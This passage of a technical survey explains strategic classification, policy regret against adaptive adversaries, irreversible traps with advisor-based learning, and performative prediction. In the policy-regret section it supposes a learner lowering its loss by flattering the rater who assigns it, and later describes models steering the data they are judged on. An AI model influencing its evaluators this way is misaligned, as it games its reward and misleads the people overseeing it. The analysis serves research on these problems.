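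The same lemmas support a smaller limit than the paper's. The algorithm never updates on a positive person who has moved, because moving gets that person accepted. When it updates on a negative person who has moved, the surrogate is the point on the line w·x = 0 closest to the true position, so it is no longer than z. R can therefore replace R + α, which brings the limit back to 100. In this idealised model, a learner that knows α exactly can keep the original guarantee.

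The repaired algorithm makes one mistake across A, B and C. After it corrects for A, its weights are (1, 0) and it requires a score of 0.5. B moves by 0.5 and passes, while C would have to move by 1 to pass.

### What the learner must know about people's reach

If the learner does not know α, it can search for it. If its guess α′ is too high, people who cannot reach the threshold stay where they are, and some of their scores may fall in the gap that should be empty. A single score in that gap proves that the guess was too high. If the guess is too low by no more than γ/2, the surrogates keep at least half the original margin, and the algorithm makes at most 4(R + α′ + γ/2)²/γ² mistakes. If it makes more, the guess was too low by more than γ/2.

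The learner can therefore work out from each failure which way to adjust, and it can find a good enough guess by repeatedly halving the range. With R = 1 and γ = 0.1 there are 20 candidate values, so five rounds are enough. In total, the learner makes at most on the order of (R²/γ²) log(R/γ) mistakes, and Ahmadi and colleagues show that it does not need to know γ in advance either.

The same argument covers people with different reaches only if their reaches differ by at most γ/2. With a margin of γ = 0.1, the theorem holds if one applicant can move 0.50 and another 0.55. It does not cover a population in which some people can pay for professional help with their applications and others cannot, which I expect is the more common case for a lender or a university.

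The cost of moving can also be a weighted ℓ1 cost, where each feature has its own cost per unit of change and the total is the sum across features. People then tend to change whichever feature improves their score most per unit of cost, so they no longer move in the direction of w, and a change that helps under w might count against them under w*. To prevent this, the analysis includes the assumption that a higher value of a feature never counts against anyone under w*, and the algorithm resets any negative weight to zero. It makes at most (1 + (d + 1)(R + α)²)/γ² mistakes, where d is the number of features and α is now the furthest anyone will move along a single feature. With the same figures as before, the limit is 2,575 for ten features and 225,325 for a thousand, whereas the limit in the original theorem did not depend on the number of features. When the feature costs are unknown, the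 paper gives a solution only for the case where people can manipulate a single feature.

A separator that does not pass through the origin is also harder to learn. The usual solution is to add an extra feature, but people cannot change that feature, so they no longer move in the direction of the extended weights and the proof fails. The alternative is to try a series of new origins between one known positive and one known negative example, which raises the bound to 16R(2R + α)²/γ³, or 100,000 with the figures above.

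### Correct decisions that still require people to move

A mistake bound counts only wrong decisions. A creditworthy applicant who has to open an unnecessary credit card to get a loan still receives the right decision, so she isn't counted. Under the repaired Perceptron, everyone with a true score between 0 and α has to make an unnecessary change like this to be accepted.

Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification*, show that the strategic Perceptron may lead to infinitely many manipulations even though it makes a finite number of mistakes. They address this by seeking the separator with the widest margin on the true features.

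With a wide enough margin, a threshold can exclude unqualified people without requiring qualified people to move. If unqualified people score at most −γ and can raise their scores by at most α, they reach at most α − γ, so a threshold just above that keeps them out. Qualified people score at least γ, so they all pass without moving if γ is more than half of α. For α = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, any threshold above 0.2 and up to 0.3 works. For γ = 0.1, the threshold has to be above 0.4, so a qualified person with a score of 0.2 must still move to pass.

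Shen and colleagues give two algorithms. At each update, the first finds the widest-margin separator for all the corrected examples so far. The second replaces this calculation, which grows as examples accumulate, with an approximate step that takes less computation. Under the paper's assumptions, both make finitely many mistakes and cause finitely many manipulations. If people also arrive according to a suitable random process, both converge with probability 1 to the maximum-margin separator of the true features, even though the learner may never have seen those features unaltered. A mistake bound alone does not guarantee this convergence. In tests on data from a lending platform and on synthetic data, the first algorithm generally had the fewest mistakes and manipulations and came closest to the maximum-margin rule.

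### When no rule fits everyone

The original Perceptron tolerates a few inconsistent examples, but the strategic version may not tolerate even one. In a third example from Ahmadi and colleagues, α is 5 and five people arrive in order:

- (4, 3), who should be rejected
- (−1, −7), who should be rejected
- (3, 2), who should be accepted
- (−1, 7), who should be rejected
- (3, −2), who should be accepted

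The last four people then keep returning. The rule w* = (1, 0) classifies everyone correctly except the first person, who appears only once. If nobody could change their data, Mohri and Rostamizadeh's hinge-loss bound would limit the ordinary Perceptron to 86 mistakes. When people can change their data, the strategic Perceptron gets every decision wrong forever.

After the first correction, the learner's weights are (−4, −3) and their overlap with w* is −4, but the proof relied on the overlap never being negative. Under these weights, people would improve their scores by moving left, so the learner tries to undo such a move by shifting the second person 5 to the right. This places them at (3, −4), on the side of w* where qualified people belong. The resulting correction lowers the overlap to −7, the next one raises it back to −4, and the pattern continues. Nobody in this example changes their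 features, so the failure comes from the learner's attempt to undo manipulation.

The paper proves a bound in terms of the hinge loss on the surrogate points, but those points depend on the learner's own history and may be badly placed, as they are here. It leaves open whether any algorithm has a mistake bound in terms of the hinge loss on the true features.

Two later papers claim to resolve this problem, and they give different kinds of answer. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2023) reports a bound that does use the true features. The learner accepts everyone in a few randomly chosen rounds, so nobody has a reason to change their data in those rounds and the learner sees genuine data. This adds a term of order √T to the bound after T rounds, even when the true features are separable. The average error from this term shrinks towards zero as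 T grows, but the total is no longer finite.

*The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns from people whom the classifier rejects. Their data are genuine, because nobody changes their data if they will be rejected anyway. The algorithm requests labels only for rejected people in a narrow band of directions close to the boundary, and it updates the classifier when one of them turns out to be qualified. It can ignore mistaken acceptances without losing information when the population is symmetric, because every point has an equally informative mirror image on the other side of the origin. With high probability, the algorithm finds a rule that disagrees with the best linear rule no more often than a chosen error rate. The number of labels it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, and only logarithmically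 as the chosen error rate shrinks.

This result shows that a strategic learner can cope with some noise, but it does not settle the question as posed in the 2020 paper. Balcan and Beyhaghi assume that true features are spread uniformly over a ball, though they say the result extends to populations that are not too far from uniform. They also assume that the learner knows the cost of moving and that the share of inconsistent labels is somewhat smaller than the learner's target error rate. The theorem contains no hinge-loss bound and does not apply to sequences like the five-person example. The method also requires the true labels of people the classifier rejects. A lender that refuses a loan never sees whether the applicant would have repaid, so someone would have to review those applications by hand.

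### Mistake bounds for other kinds of rule

For rules that aren't linear, theorists use a manipulation graph to describe how people can change their features. Each point is a possible set of features, and a link from one point to another means that a person with the first set can pretend to have the second. Let Δ be the largest number of alternatives that any one person can reach. The learner has a list H of candidate rules, one of which makes no errors once people have responded to it.

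The halving algorithm relies on each mistake eliminating at least half of the candidate rules. When people can manipulate their data, a mistake may eliminate none. Ahmadi and colleagues show this in their 2023 paper with a star-shaped graph, in which a central point has links to and from Δ outer points. Each candidate rule accepts one outer point and rejects everything else. Suppose a qualified person starts at the centre. Every candidate would classify this person correctly, because the person would move to the point it accepts. But only one candidate accepts each outer point, so the majority rule rejects every point, and the person is rejected wherever they move. The learner has made a mistake but can't eliminate any candidates, since all of them were right, and the same thing can happen in every round.

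Counting votes by how each candidate would treat people after they move does not help. The centre then wins every vote, so the learner accepts it. An unqualified person at an outer point moves to the centre and is accepted. Only the candidate that accepts that outer point would have made this error, but the learner sees the person only at the centre, so it cannot tell which candidate to remove.

The paper's algorithm solves this by accepting a point far more readily, whenever at least a fraction 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining candidates accept it.

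If the algorithm wrongly accepts someone, it removes every candidate rule that accepts the point where the person appeared, which is at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the list. The correct rule stays on the list, because an unqualified person cannot reach any point it accepts. If the algorithm wrongly rejects someone, that person did not move, so each point within reach was accepted by less than 1/(Δ + 2) of the candidate rules. There are at most Δ + 1 such points, counting the person's own, so at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the rules reject all of them, and the algorithm removes those rules. It therefore makes at most (Δ + 2) ln|H| mistakes. For 1,024 candidate rules and ten alternatives per person, the bound is 83 mistakes, compared with 10 for halving without manipulation.

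The dependence on Δ is unavoidable in some cases. On the star, whatever rule the learner publishes, an opponent can send a person whom that rule misclassifies but all except at most one of the candidates classify correctly. If the rule accepts the centre, the opponent sends an unqualified person from an outer point. If it accepts only outer points, the opponent sends an unqualified person who is already at one of them. If it accepts nothing, the opponent sends a qualified person at the centre. Each mistake rules out at most one candidate, so the opponent can force any deterministic learner to make at least Δ − 1 mistakes. With 1,024 outer points and 1,024 candidates, that is 1,023. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) points out that a learner can always use the candidates one at a time and discard each when it errs. On this star, that crude method makes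 at most 1,023 mistakes, so no deterministic method can guarantee fewer.

Yet a large Δ does not always make learning hard. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang, 2024) gives the exact worst-case number of mistakes for the best deterministic learner, for any list of rules and any graph. It adapts Littlestone's measure for the ordinary setting, which represents an opponent's plan as a tree. Each point of the tree is an example, each branch is a mistake the learner might make on it, and every path must have a rule consistent with all the mistakes along it. The depth of the deepest such tree is the number of mistakes the opponent can force.

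With manipulation, the tree needs more branches. A wrongly rejected person has not moved, so the learner sees their true features. A wrongly accepted person may have come from any point with a link to the one where they appeared. The learner must therefore keep every candidate that would have rejected at least one of those points. This means the learner learns less from a wrong acceptance than from a wrong rejection, so the optimal algorithm accepts a point only if a wrong acceptance there would reduce the number of further mistakes an opponent could force.

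The difference from the earlier bound is greatest when there are infinitely many points and anyone can pretend to be anyone else. Δ is then infinite, so (Δ + 2) ln|H| gives no finite limit, but the exact bound is one mistake. Any rule that accepts even one point in effect accepts everyone, so the learner chooses only between accepting everyone and accepting no one. The guarantee is limited, though, because it assumes that some rule is perfect, which in this setting requires everyone to have the same label.

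Deterministic learners do much worse if no candidate is perfect. The 2023 paper bounds their mistakes by e(Δ + 2)(ln|H| + L), where L is the number of mistakes the best candidate would make if people responded to it. With 1,024 candidates, ten alternatives per person (Δ = 10) and L = 100, the bound is about 3,490 mistakes. The paper also gives cases where every deterministic learner makes at least Δ times as many mistakes as the best candidate.

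Choosing the classifier at random can remove this factor, but the timing matters. If applicants respond to the published probabilities before the learner draws a classifier, a factor of about Δ/2 remains in the worst case. If the learner draws first and shows the classifier to each arriving applicant, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. It grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3) when the sequence of applicants is fixed in advance, and to roughly T^(3/4) when an opponent picks each applicant based on past rounds. Unlike a hostile labeller, an applicant who sees the draw only wants to be accepted, and a qualified applicant wants the same outcome as the learner. The opponent must still pick each applicant without seeing the draw.

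The exact theory does not yet extend to randomised learners. Without manipulation, randomising reduces the worst-case number of mistakes by at most a factor of two. Ahmadi and colleagues (2024) give examples with manipulation where the reduction exceeds any fixed factor, but they leave open what determines its size.

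## Does low regret show that a learner did well when its actions change later losses?

The applicants in strategic classification respond only to the rule they face that day, but many reactions last longer. A user who has had too many notifications from an app may ignore the next one, however useful it is, so an action today changes the loss of every action tomorrow. The regret bounds from agnostic learning can still apply in this setting, because they allow for a labeller who reacts to earlier predictions. But Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argued in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that regret loses much of its meaning once losses depend on the learner's earlier actions.

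Let X₁, …, X_T be the learner's actions over T rounds, and let ℓₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) be the loss in round t. This loss lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on the whole history. With E for the expected value, the usual definition is

ordinary regret = E[Σ ℓₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of E[Σ ℓₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)].

The second term is the loss of a rival who plays y in every round. But only the last action in each bracket is the rival's. The earlier ones are still the learner's, so the rival faces losses that the learner provoked, and nobody could have obtained that total by actually playing y throughout. Arora and colleagues proposed replacing the whole history:

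policy regret = E[Σ ℓₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of Σ ℓₜ(y, …, y).

Standard regret and policy regret are equal if the adversary is oblivious, meaning that the learner's past actions don't affect the losses it sets, but they can differ widely if the adversary is adaptive and reacts to those actions.

Suppose that each day an app either sends a notification or stays quiet, and its loss is the share of users who stay away that day. After a quiet day, 20 per cent stay away if the app is quiet again and none do if it sends a notification. After a day with a notification, everyone stays away whatever the app does. The table gives the results over 100 days, assuming the day before them was quiet.

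| What the app does | Total loss | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifies every day | 99 | 0 | 79 |
| Notifies every other day | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Stays quiet | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The app that drives its users away has no ordinary regret, because on almost every day both options were equally bad. The quiet app has the lowest loss of the three but the highest ordinary regret, because it is compared with an imaginary app that sends a notification every day, always to users who have never received one. A learner can therefore achieve low regret by "learning how to make its competitors look bad", as Arora and colleagues put it.

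### When the first action decides everything

Policy regret is a fairer measure, but no learner can keep it low against every adaptive adversary. An adversary that reacts only to the first action is enough to prove this. Let y be an action that the learner picks in the first round with probability p > 0. The loss in that round is 0. From the second round on, every action has a loss of 1 if the first action was y, and 0 otherwise.

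The learner's expected total loss is p(T − 1). Playing any other action throughout would have given zero loss, so policy regret is at least p(T − 1), which grows linearly with T. Ordinary regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in each round.

With two actions, the learner chooses one of them in the first round with a probability of at least one half, so the adversary can cause an expected policy regret of 5,000 or more over 10,001 rounds. Choosing at random doesn't help here, although it does protect a learner from a labeller who wants to contradict it. The adversary needs to know only the probabilities, and nothing the learner does after the first round makes any difference.

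Arora and colleagues also describe an adversary built to defeat EXP3, a standard algorithm for bandit problems, in which the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. EXP3 keeps a probability for each action and lowers it when the action does badly. The adversary copies these calculations so that it can set each action's loss equal to that action's current probability. The probabilities then even out, and EXP3's total loss grows in proportion to T. If the learner had played any one action throughout, its average loss would have shrunk to zero.

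### Adversaries with short memories

A guarantee is possible if the adversary has bounded memory, meaning that the loss in each round depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. The learner can then use a standard algorithm, as long as the learner rarely changes its action. It divides the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds, with τ greater than m. The algorithm picks an action at the start of each block, and the learner repeats that action until the block ends. The algorithm then receives the block's average loss as if it were the loss of a single round.

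Three amounts add up to the bound on policy regret:

- The standard algorithm plays T/τ rounds of its own. If its ordinary regret after J rounds is at most C√J, its regret here is at most C√(T/τ). Each of its rounds stands for τ real ones, which makes C√(Tτ).
- In the first m rounds of a block, the losses may still reflect the previous block's action, so the ordinary comparison can misjudge a fixed action by up to 1 per round. This adds at most mT/τ over all the blocks. After those m rounds, the adversary remembers only the current action, and the rival faces the losses that a fixed choice would really have brought.
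- The rounds left over at the end add at most τ.

The total is C√(Tτ) + mT/τ + τ. Longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. If τ grows in proportion to T^(1/3), the first two terms grow in proportion to T^(2/3), so the average policy regret per round approaches zero.

For EXP3 with two actions, C is about 3.1. If m = 5, the best block length for a million rounds is about 218, and the bound is about 69,000, or 7 per cent of the rounds. For a billion rounds, the bound is 0.7 per cent of the rounds. The learner can achieve this rate without knowing m, but the bound is larger. The block length that Arora and colleagues suggest for an unknown memory is 47 here, which raises the bound for a million rounds to about 128,000.

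The same approach works for opponents that respond with a whole strategy. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), the opponent chooses its policy for each episode in response to the learner's last m policies, so its response stops changing once the learner has kept one policy for m episodes. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) instead lets the adversary remember everything but limits its total reaction to the learner's history to at most order √T. This rules out the adversary in the impossibility proof, which changes every later loss from 0 to 1 because of a single action.

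### Is T^(2/3) the best possible rate?

In ordinary bandit problems, regret need only grow like √T. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, proved that the slower rate for adversaries with memory is unavoidable, apart from logarithmic factors, even when the adversary is mild. Their adversary fixes all the basic losses in advance and adds 1 to the loss whenever the learner changes its action, so the adversary has to remember only the previous round.

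One action is better than the rest by a small gap g in every round, but all the losses rise and fall together in a random pattern. While the learner repeats one action, it cannot tell whether a low loss comes from the action or from the pattern. It can find out which action is better only by comparing losses before and after it switches actions.

If the pattern were fresh noise in every round, the learner could average it out over one long run of each action and would rarely need to switch. An ordinary random walk would drift outside the range from 0 to 1. Dekel and colleagues instead set each round's level by adding noise to the level of a particular earlier round. The earlier round's number is the current round's number in binary with its last 1 changed to a 0, so round 180 (10110100) builds on round 176 (10110000). Each level is then the sum of at most about log₂T noise terms, which keeps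 it in range, and each switch gives the learner only about log₂T useful comparisons.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the learner needs about 1/g² switches to detect a gap of g. The adversary sets g to T^(−1/3), so detection takes about T^(2/3) switches and adds about that much loss. A learner that switches less often can't identify the better action and loses about gT, which is also T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, the gap would be 0.01 and the learner would lose roughly 10,000 either way.

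Dekel and colleagues also show that if an algorithm guarantees regret of order √T when switching actions adds no loss, an adversary can force it to switch a number of times that grows almost in proportion to T. Such an algorithm does well by the ordinary measure, but if each switch adds 1 to its loss, its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed action by an amount that also grows almost in proportion to T.

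A learner that sees the losses of all the actions can keep its regret to order √T despite switching costs. Feng and Loh (2018) proved in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* that this advantage disappears against some other adversaries with a memory of one round. In their construction, today's loss depends on how good yesterday's action was. The learner then finds out nothing about the alternatives to yesterday's action by seeing all of today's losses, and the best rate is again T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

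*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) also settles the logarithmic factor in the best possible regret for bandits with switching costs. With a fixed number of actions, this regret is of order (T/log T)^(2/3), and a learner that plays only one action in each block cannot achieve it. Gan's algorithm switches up to four times within a block, at random times, and gives more weight to the losses it observes close to a switch.

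### When the two kinds of regret conflict

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) state in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that against some adversaries a learner can achieve low policy regret or low ordinary regret, but never both. By this result, low policy regret does not guarantee low ordinary regret, even though policy regret looks like the stricter standard.

The notification app is such a case. Its ordinary regret is at least 0.2 times the number of quiet days that follow another quiet day. To keep ordinary regret low, the app must send a notification at least about every other day. Its average loss is then at least about 0.5, compared with 0.2 for staying quiet, so its policy regret grows by 0.3 or more per day. To keep policy regret low, the app must stay quiet on almost all days, and its ordinary regret then grows by almost 0.2 per day.

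The paper's main text gives a different example, which does not quite work as described. It uses gains instead of losses. An action earns ½ if it repeats the previous two actions, 1 if the previous two were the same and it differs from them, and 0 if the previous two differed from each other. Always repeating one action earns ½ per round. But a learner that cycles through a, a, b, b earns 1 and 0 alternately, which also averages ½, and a fixed action scored against that history earns only ⅜, so both kinds of regret are low. The notification example does not allow this, so the theorem's conclusion still holds.

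Arora and colleagues (2018) then consider two self-interested players. If both use stable algorithms with low ordinary regret, each also has low policy regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the opponent's last m moves would barely change its choice probabilities. For EXP3, these changes add up to at most order m√T over T rounds. A player facing a stable opponent would have met almost the same response whatever it had done in the last m rounds, so its ordinary regret is close to its policy regret.

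However, the theorem uses a version of policy regret that replaces only the last m actions. A stable opponent can change a great deal over thousands of rounds, and this measure excludes what the learner loses through that gradual change. The rival strategy is also limited to one fixed action. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes a measure that allows rival strategies to change over time but restricts how they use their memory of past play.

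When a learner can influence the person who assigns its losses, reducing its policy regret may require influencing that person in ways the designers would not want. Suppose a rater gives a loss of 0 to any answer that follows a flattering one and 0.3 to any answer that follows an honest one. In each round, a flattering answer and an honest answer would get the same loss, so an honest learner has no ordinary regret. But its policy regret is 0.3 per round, and it can reduce this only by flattering the rater. This happens because policy regret measures the full effect of the learner's actions on the recorded losses, whether or not the designers want the learner to seek that effect.

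### Actions that cannot be undone

When the adversary's memory is bounded, every mistake stops affecting the losses after m rounds. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example of a mistake whose effect is permanent. The learner earns 1 per round as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a state, which Kosoy calls a trap, where it earns 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions swap roles.

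A learner that doesn't know which environment it is in has nothing to guide its first move. If it picks a with probability p, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. One of these probabilities is at least one half, so in that environment the learner loses on average about half the available reward or more. No learner can explore safely here without help, because it can only find out which environment it is in by making a move that may trap it.

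Standard guarantees in reinforcement learning avoid the problem by assumption. Some rule out traps. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the environment after each one or compare the learner with an optimal policy that starts from wherever the learner's earlier episodes left it. The second method repeats the flaw in ordinary regret, because a learner in a trap is compared with a policy that starts in the same trap, so it accumulates no further regret. Kosoy points out that algorithms with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter. Q-learning's convergence theorem cannot apply to environments with traps either, because a learner that keeps trying every action will enter a trap and never return to the states outside it.

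Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, asked how easy it must be to recover from mistakes for learning to succeed. They call an environment recoverable if the best long-run average reward is still achievable after any finite sequence of actions. This condition is too weak to guarantee success. For example, a rater might respond to a mistake in round k by giving no reward for the next k rounds. The learner can always recover, but the mistake roughly halves its average reward by round 2k, however large k is. If the learner has to keep experimenting, its average may never settle.

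Ryabko and Hutter's stronger condition, value-stability, limits how much reward the learner loses while recovering. After any k actions, it must be able to catch up with a learner that had acted optimally from the start, except for an amount of reward that becomes negligible relative to k. They prove that for any countable list of value-stable environments, one policy achieves the best average reward in all of them. If the environments are merely recoverable, they can guarantee only that the average repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to the best value, and it may fall in between.

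The policy tries to earn the best average reward of one environment on the list, occasionally tries for the higher rewards that other environments would allow, and discards environments that the evidence contradicts. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Arora and colleagues (2012) describe the algorithm as intractable. Bounded memory is a stricter condition that serves the same purpose, but it gives a practical method with a definite rate.

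### Asking an advisor

If mistakes can be permanent, the learner needs information from a source other than its own trial and error. In each round of Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the learner can act for itself or let an advisor act. When the advisor acts, the learner sees what the advisor did and what happened next.

The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's habits. At regular intervals it draws a hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It takes an action only if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list, and otherwise delegates to the advisor. It drops hypotheses that have become very improbable. In the example with two actions, it would delegate once, see which action the advisor took, rule out the other environment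 and then act alone.

In every state, the advisor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and it must take some optimal action with more than a fixed minimum probability. Kosoy calls such an advisor sane, but it need not be good. In an environment without traps, an advisor that chose completely at random would qualify, and a learner that always delegated to it would do badly, so the learner has to become better than its advisor.

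Kosoy proves that regret then grows at most like n^(3/4), where n is the learner's planning horizon in rounds, and that with high probability the number of delegations is at most of order n^(1/4). This regret compares the learner with a policy that was optimal from the first round, so the loss from falling into a trap counts in full. For a horizon of a million rounds, these expressions are about 32,000 and 32, but the bounds multiply them by large constants. With ten hypotheses, two actions and a one-in-ten minimum chance of an optimal action, the regret bound rules out a total loss only for horizons longer than about 28 million rounds, even if we set the theorem's unspecified constant to 1 and assume that recoverable errors cause no loss. The learner's settings also have to be adjusted to the horizon in advance.

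An earlier version of the result appeared in Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017). In the comments on the Alignment Forum, a reader called michaelcohen objected that the theorem seems to apply only to ergodic environments, in which the learner can always get back to any state, since the proof discards all states that are unreachable from the starting state. This objection appears to be mistaken, because the proof keeps traps, which the learner can reach from the start but can't get back from. The reader also questioned a remark that standard regret bounds apply only to learning in episodes. The 2019 paper says more carefully that most known bounds either use episodes or assume there are no traps.

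The demand on the advisor is a more serious limitation. People occasionally make fatal mistakes, and the learner could make them too, because the algorithm treats any action that the advisor might take as safe. The 2017 version allows for corrupt states, in which the advisor and the reward signal become unreliable. But it requires that the advisor never lead the learner from a sound state into a corrupt one, and that there always be a nearly optimal action that avoids corruption. Kosoy calls the demand on the advisor unrealistic for humans and notes that it makes the framework unsuitable for studying how AI could help prevent catastrophes, since the advisor must already be able to avoid them all.

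*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the earlier restriction to finite environments. It gives an algorithm for environments with irreversible actions and infinitely many states, in which the learner asks a mentor for help and applies what it learns to similar states. Under standard assumptions from online learning, both the learner's regret and its number of requests for help grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

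## When does retraining on data the model has influenced settle, and on what?

The learner in Kosoy's framework can react after every action, but developers of predictive models usually work in larger steps. They collect data, fit a model, deploy it, and later fit a new one to data from the people it has affected. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant more interest. The higher rate makes default more likely, and the outcome becomes training data for the bank's next model.

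*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave a general theory of this process. It describes a model by its parameters θ, a list of numbers, and defines a distribution map D, where D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. Retraining, or repeated risk minimisation, means choosing each new model to have the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest average loss on the data that its own deployment produces. Retraining a stable model returns the same model, so the process has settled.

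### When influence is weak

Their convergence theorem depends on three constants:

- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data react to a change of model. If the parameters of two models are a distance of 1 apart, we can pair up the data points they produce so that the points in each pair are on average at most ε apart.
- The smoothness L limits how strongly the data affect the fit. If a data point moves by 1, the slope of its loss, as the parameters vary, changes by at most L.
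- The curvature m is the least that the loss bends. At a distance d from the best-fitting model, the slope of the average loss is at least md.

If ε is below m/L, retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a later survey with the same main title, give a short proof. Take any two models θ and θ′, and let G(θ) and G(θ′) be the models that one round of retraining makes from them. On data from θ′, the slope of the loss at G(θ′) is zero, because G(θ′) is the best fit. Data from θ differ by at most ε|θ − θ′| on average, so switching to them changes that slope by at most Lε|θ − θ′|. But the best fit to data from θ is G(θ), so the slope at G(θ′) must be at least m times the distance between the two. Therefore

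m|G(θ) − G(θ′)| ≤ Lε|θ − θ′|.

One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εL/m. If this factor is below 1, retraining converges to the same stable model from every starting point. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to that model at least 1,024-fold, while with a factor of 0.99, a 1,000-fold reduction can take 688 rounds.

A one-number example from Perdomo and colleagues shows that the condition is tight. The model predicts θ, the outcome is always 1 + εθ, and the loss is the squared error. Here m = L, so the theorem requires ε to be below 1. Each retraining sets the prediction to the last outcome, and the first prediction is 0. If ε = 0.5, the next predictions are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and they converge to 2, where the outcome is also 2. If ε = 1, they are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no stable prediction exists. If ε = 2, they are 1, 3, 7, 15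 and so on, moving away from the only stable prediction, −1.

The curvature of the loss matters just as much. Suppose predictions must lie between −1 and 1, and the loss is the outcome multiplied by the prediction, which has no curvature. The best prediction is then −1 for any positive outcome and 1 for any negative one. Even if the outcome is only 0.001 times the prediction, the stable prediction is 0, but retraining from anywhere else ends up alternating between −1 and 1.

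The theorem also assumes that each round supplies unlimited data. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, calculated the error when every model trains on the same number of new observations. Suppose the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, their mean rises by 0.5 for each unit of prediction, and each round has 100 observations. The prediction never settles, and its typical distance from the stable value levels off at about 0.12. If the mean rises by 0.9 per unit, the distance levels off at 0.23. Without influence it would still be 0.10, because each round discards the earlier data, so influence makes an existing error worse. The error shrinks to zero if the samples grow over time, or if training resists changes to the model more strongly in each round.

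### A stable model need not be the best one

A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data it would produce. Stable and optimal models are the same when the data source is fixed, but neither property implies the other when the model influences its data.

Kabra and Patel show that the difference between the prediction retraining settles on and the one with the lowest loss can depend on what the model influences. Suppose a prediction θ shifts only the mean outcome, which is 1 + 0.5θ, while the standard deviation stays at 1. If the loss is half the squared error, retraining converges to a prediction of 2, and no other prediction has a lower loss.

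Now suppose the standard deviation also depends on the prediction and equals 1 + 0.5θ. The prediction with the lowest squared error is still the mean, so retraining still converges to 2. The standard deviation there is 2, so the loss is half of 4, or 2. This is twice the lowest possible loss, which a model that always predicted 0 would achieve. That model would produce outcomes with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so its loss would be half of 1 + 1, or 1. In general, the excess loss as a share of the minimum is s²/(1 − b)², where s is the rise in the standard deviation per unit of prediction and b is the rise in the mean.

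The optimal model also has a fault. It predicts 0 when the average outcome is 1, because predicting 0 keeps outcomes predictable. The same kind of error appears in an example from Perdomo and colleagues, restated here in terms of clicks. Half of all visitors lean towards clicking, and their chance of clicking rises when the model predicts a higher one. With a lean of 0.1 and an influence of 0.3, the stable model predicts that 64.3 per cent of these visitors will click, and 64.3 per cent do. The optimal model predicts 75 per cent, but only 67.5 per cent click. The exaggeration reduces the overall squared error because it makes people's behaviour less random.

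Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce the loss: learning, which fits the current data better, and steering, which changes the data so that a lower loss becomes possible. The performative optimum can involve steering, so it isn't necessarily what the designers intended either. A company that wants accurate forecasts might reasonably prefer the stable model despite its higher measured loss.

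A developer who does want the optimum can sometimes reach it by adding a penalty on large predictions. If the standard deviation in Kabra and Patel's example were 1 + 0.25θ, the optimal prediction would be 0.8, and retraining would converge to it with a penalty of 0.75 times half the squared prediction. Choosing this penalty requires knowing how both the mean and the standard deviation respond to the model. A penalty also can't move predictions past zero to an optimum on the other side, because it only pulls them towards zero. Reaching the optimum of exactly 0 in the earlier case would take an infinite penalty.

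Checking that a model is stable is much easier than checking that it is optimal. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a developer can test stability by refitting on data from the model already in use. Testing optimality requires comparing that model with how every other model would perform once deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict them. The distinction matters less when influence is weak. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2Kε/m, where K is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by 1.

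### When influence is strong or abrupt

Suppose every patient falls ill without treatment, the treatment always works, and a clinic treats everyone whose predicted risk is at least one half. If the model predicts a risk of 1 for everyone, the clinic treats everyone and nobody falls ill, so retraining lowers the prediction to 0. The clinic then treats nobody, everyone falls ill, and retraining returns the prediction to 1. No stable prediction exists, because a tiny change in the prediction across one half reverses every outcome. This is another example from Perdomo and colleagues, with the clinic added.

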